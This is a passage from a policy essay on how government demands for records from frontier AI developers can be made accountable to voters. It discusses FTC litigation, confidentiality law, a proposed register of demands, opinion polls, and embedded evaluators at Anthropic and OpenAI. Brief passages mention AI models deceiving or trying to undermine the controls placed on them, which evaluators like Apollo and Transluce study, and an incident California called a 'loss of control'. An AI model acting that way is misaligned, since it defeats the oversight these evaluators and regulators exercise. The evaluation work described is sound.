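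That reply is convincing when the judge's reason comes from the statute, partly because Congress can correct her. If a judge decided that the FTC's mandate did not cover tests of unreleased models, Congress could extend the mandate to include them. It might never do so, but elected officials would still have the final choice.

Refusing a demand on constitutional grounds is different, because an ordinary legislative majority can't reverse a ruling that upholds the refusal. Boasberg presented his ruling partly as a reading of the agency's mandate. Erin in the Morning's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Government Has Animus Towards Trans People* quotes him as writing that Congress would never have given an agency "license to run roughshod" over First Amendment rights. He is surely right about Congress, but the limit comes from the Constitution and would apply whatever Congress intended.

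There is still a democratic case for such rulings. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that unelected judges are easiest to justify when they protect the political process itself. Voters need critics and reporters to tell them what officials are doing so that they can hold those officials responsible. They lose that information if officials can overwhelm their critics with demands for documents. By the same argument, judges should defer more when a company's only objection is that its logs are embarrassing or expensive to collect.

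The harder problem is that the result may depend on which judge hears the case. WPATH sued in Washington and won. The FTC then sued in Texas before Judge Reed O'Connor, whom Tushnet expects to be far more sympathetic to the agency. In its Texas filing, *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the FTC accused WPATH of "brazen gamesmanship" for asking the Washington court to intervene. Each side seems to have sued where it expected to win, and a judge chosen that way is poorly placed to protect anyone's mandate.

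AI developers could face the same contest. The FTC may enforce a demand in any district where the recipient does business, which is almost anywhere for a company with users nationwide. Congress could require both sides to bring disputes over a demand, and any later lawsuit about the same conduct, in the district where the company is headquartered. Most frontier developers would then appear before judges in northern California, who the FTC might fear would favor local employers. A random draw among several districts would be fairer because neither side could choose its judge.

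## Reporting back to voters, and voluntary disclosure as a substitute

A judge can stop an unlawful demand for information. If a demand is lawful but most people would object to it, only voters can hold anyone responsible, and they have to know about it first. Americans learned of the FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic from Axios, a news site. A spokesperson then confirmed the story, and the agency declined to say more about its investigation, according to CBS News.

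In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship in which an official has to explain what he did, others can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. Voters impose those consequences through elections. The official who signed a demand for information has to explain it, back through the chain of delegation, to the people in whose name he signed it.

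In the example of a four-step chain of fairly faithful agents, voters who hear about every decision and reverse half of the wrong ones raise agreement from 56% to 78%. If they hear about one decision in ten, agreement rises only to 59%.

### Where the documents go

Under the FTC Act, only authorised FTC employees may examine what a company hands over in response to a civil investigative demand, unless the company agrees or one of a few exceptions applies. The agency can use the material in court and share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. It doesn't have to release any of it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Documents that a company volunteers in place of a demand get the same protection.

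The Act also lets the FTC publish the results of its investigations and studies if it leaves out trade secrets and confidential business information. In January 2025, for example, it published a staff report on the AI partnerships it had asked about a year earlier. A civil investigative demand usually becomes public only if the company petitions against it or tells its investors, or if the FTC sues or settles. The commissioners can usually drop an investigation without telling anyone.

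Congressional committees can get much more, because the Act's confidentiality rules don't prevent the FTC from giving them a company's documents. The company is entitled to notice of the request but can't block it. Individual members of Congress don't have this privilege, so the 29 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August had no more right to the FTC's files than a journalist would. From January, their party's committee chairs can ask for those files, including the companies' answers to the October demands.

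Ferguson might still refuse. Administrations of both parties have resisted giving Congress files from open investigations, and a president who controls the FTC could try to claim executive privilege over them. If a committee did get the files, the company would have to rely on the committee to keep them confidential. At a subcommittee meeting in 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so.

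Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules make leaks less likely, but deleting the data could also destroy the evidence needed to check whether officials had asked for too much.

Anyone who lives in the EU can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission may refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In competition cases, the EU's courts let the Commission presume that these exceptions cover its whole file, and it would probably claim the same for AI cases. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, can inspect the file and judge whether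 a refusal was fair. A parliamentary committee of inquiry can also ask for the file, but the Commission can cite secrecy.

California exempts developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature and the governor. Developers may redact parts of the safety plans they publish, but they must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. From January 2027, the state must produce an annual summary of the incidents that doesn't name the companies. New York's new AI office must also report every year.

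The public can learn more from a lawsuit than from any of these rules. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Voters might never have seen that figure if Bonta, an elected official, had decided not to sue.

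### A public register of demands

An agency can protect a developer's secrets without hiding its demand for information. Since 1968, federal law has required judges and prosecutors to report wiretap orders. The federal courts publish yearly totals, along with the offences under investigation, the costs, and the arrests and convictions that followed, but not the conversations. Congress could require the FTC to publish a similar register of its demands.

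| Information | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Number of demands, by type and industry | Everyone | Every quarter |
| Purpose and legal basis of each demand | Everyone | Every quarter |
| Who signed it, and how each commissioner voted | Everyone | Every quarter |
| Recipient's name | The chair and senior minority member of each oversight committee | At once |
| Recipient's name | Everyone | When the case closes, or after 18 months |
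| Result, including a decision to take no action | Everyone | Within 30 days of the case closing |
| The company's documents | The agency, and committees that ask for them | Not published, except for evidence that becomes public in court |

For the October demand to Anthropic, the register would have listed an order to a frontier AI developer for material on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It would also have identified the resolution behind the order and the commissioner who signed it, so voters would know whether that was Ferguson or Meador.

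Leaving out a company's name gives it little protection in such a small industry. If the register showed two demands to frontier developers about break-ins, most readers would correctly guess OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay helps more, because the name would appear beside the result, and a company that the FTC had cleared might want people to see both. If the investigation was still at a delicate stage after 18 months, the commissioners could vote to keep the name secret longer, and the register would record that vote.

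Someone outside the agency should compare the register with the files. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had underreported to Congress its use of national security letters, which demand information without a judge's approval. The FTC appoints its own inspector general, so the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a better choice.

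The results are the hardest part to publish, because a useful account of what an agency learned may contain secrets. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers publish summaries of how they use their models internally and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. For example, a regulator might see exactly how a company divides its computing power between internal and public models, while everyone else gets a rougher figure. A company could also tell regulators about a new model's origins shortly before telling the public.

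Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries can't remove every risk to a company's reputation. That shouldn't be the aim of a register either, because a fact isn't a trade secret just because it is embarrassing.

A good way for an agency to handle evidence that has to stay secret is to mark each statement in its public summaries that relies on such evidence, so that readers know what they have to take on trust. METR tried to do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for which its staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report.

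### What the polls measure

In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought its pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Eight in ten adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but they may disagree about how it should do so.

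Other surveys have also found public support for regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

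None of these results is about compulsory disclosure. The closest is from the same Gallup survey. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that 72% thought independent experts should test AI products for safety. Public Citizen campaigns for regulation, but the finding is Gallup's. Someone could want independent testing without wanting the FTC to read a company's internal messages.

Many people also distrust the government that would do the regulating. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI. If Gallup's 80% and Fox's 63% came from the same group, at least 43% would both want safety rules and doubt the government's ability to regulate. This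 is only a rough guide because the two samples were different. People who hold both views have the most to gain from a public register.

Strong public support for an aim doesn't amount to consent to a particular demand. If 80% of a town's residents want fewer burglaries, that doesn't authorise the police to search a particular flat. Poll respondents also don't meet Simmons's test for consent, because they don't know that anyone might treat their answers as permission. The 1,330 people in a sample can't consent for other citizens, even if their answers show what those citizens probably think.

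Elections count for more than polls because they give people power. Lau and colleagues suggest that voters appear to have given the new Congress a mandate to address AI. On election night Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, posted that his party would need to "plant new forests" for all its subpoenas. But someone who voted for a Democrat because of a data centre near her home hasn't expressed any view about OpenAI's test logs.

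Polls could still help legislators decide what powers to grant. A good question would name the agency, the records and the drawback. For example, pollsters could ask whether the FTC should be able to make AI companies hand over records of failed safety tests, even if this delayed new products.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also allow outside scrutiny voluntarily. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that supports internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

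Anthropic went furthest, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk teams use. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of the models.

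Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

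In a separate study soon afterward, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated this acceleration. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may well be true, but Anthropic itself decided whether this reason justified the secrecy it wanted.

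Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is useful but overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. METR has some independence, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it free use of their models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture provides less independence. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the firm while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

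OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

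OpenAI chose the four organisations, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of their teams and picks the staff they may speak to. Mother Jones has a reason to be critical, since its parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own terms support part of its account. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before they discuss anything of substance.

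OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a stricter rule for interviews that Apollo quoted. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

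In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that these terms fall short of that promise. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Evaluators working inside a company can come across problems that nobody outside suspected, whereas FTC officials have to know what to ask for. METR also has Anthropic's actual agreement, so on Hobbes's account its authority to look through the company's files is clearer than the FTC's. But Anthropic grants that authority and can withdraw it whenever it wants. The people whose computers a model might enter never chose METR and can't replace it if it does a bad job.

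### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose giving private reviewers a public mandate. They argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough for AI and so leave the details to industry standards bodies. Private organisations then decide how much risk people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, which Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit.

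In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions at banks. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and companies must buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and may penalise violations. They also compete to invent better methods, while the government audits their results.

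Hadfield and Clark would address the democratic deficit by having accountable governments choose the goals and private regulators choose only the methods. This works well when the government can state its goal as a number. But they also allow goals such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents, which require someone to decide what is reasonable. If the government leaves that decision to the private regulator, it has again handed over a choice about values, much as Congress did when it gave agencies vague statutes.

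Frontier AI would be hard to regulate this way. A private regulator could have a perfect record until its client caused the first catastrophe, so the government would have few results to audit. The regulator might also have only about ten possible clients and could hardly afford to lose one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark want governments to set rules that protect the private regulators' integrity, and they accept that their model won't suit every case.

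In a regulatory market, officials would still need to demand some of a developer's own records, because they couldn't otherwise tell whether its private regulator was lenient.

### Evaluators required by law

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress write embedded evaluators into law. The essay's other four principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the government could block models it considered unsafe.

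InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests, and that states could go beyond the federal minimum. It also reports Amodei's best argument for a law, which is that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. A company that has fallen behind its competitors has the most to gain from backing out.

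Amodei's company, Anthropic, would benefit too, because it already has evaluators in place and a law would impose more new costs on its rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Representative Greg Casar thinks that slowing development isn't enough and wants to ban superintelligent AI. Neither objection is a reason to keep evaluators voluntary. A legal duty would take the decision away from Amodei, and even Casar's ban would need someone inside the companies to check that they obeyed it.

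The law would have to specify who picks the evaluators. An agency could assign them from a licensed list and pay them from a levy on all developers, which would provide the pooled funding that Anthropic says it prefers. An official accountable to voters through the chain of delegation would then control the evaluators' appointments, and a developer could not replace a team that had found something embarrassing.

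Compulsory access on this scale would also be a very broad demand for information. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on the spot, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but they haven't decided whether AI development is one of them.

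Congress could avoid most of that problem by letting a developer take an objection to an administrative judge, who would rule within days while the evaluators continued the rest of their work. The same judge could rule on redactions, in which case Anthropic would have had to persuade someone outside the company that METR's detailed estimates were too dangerous to publish.
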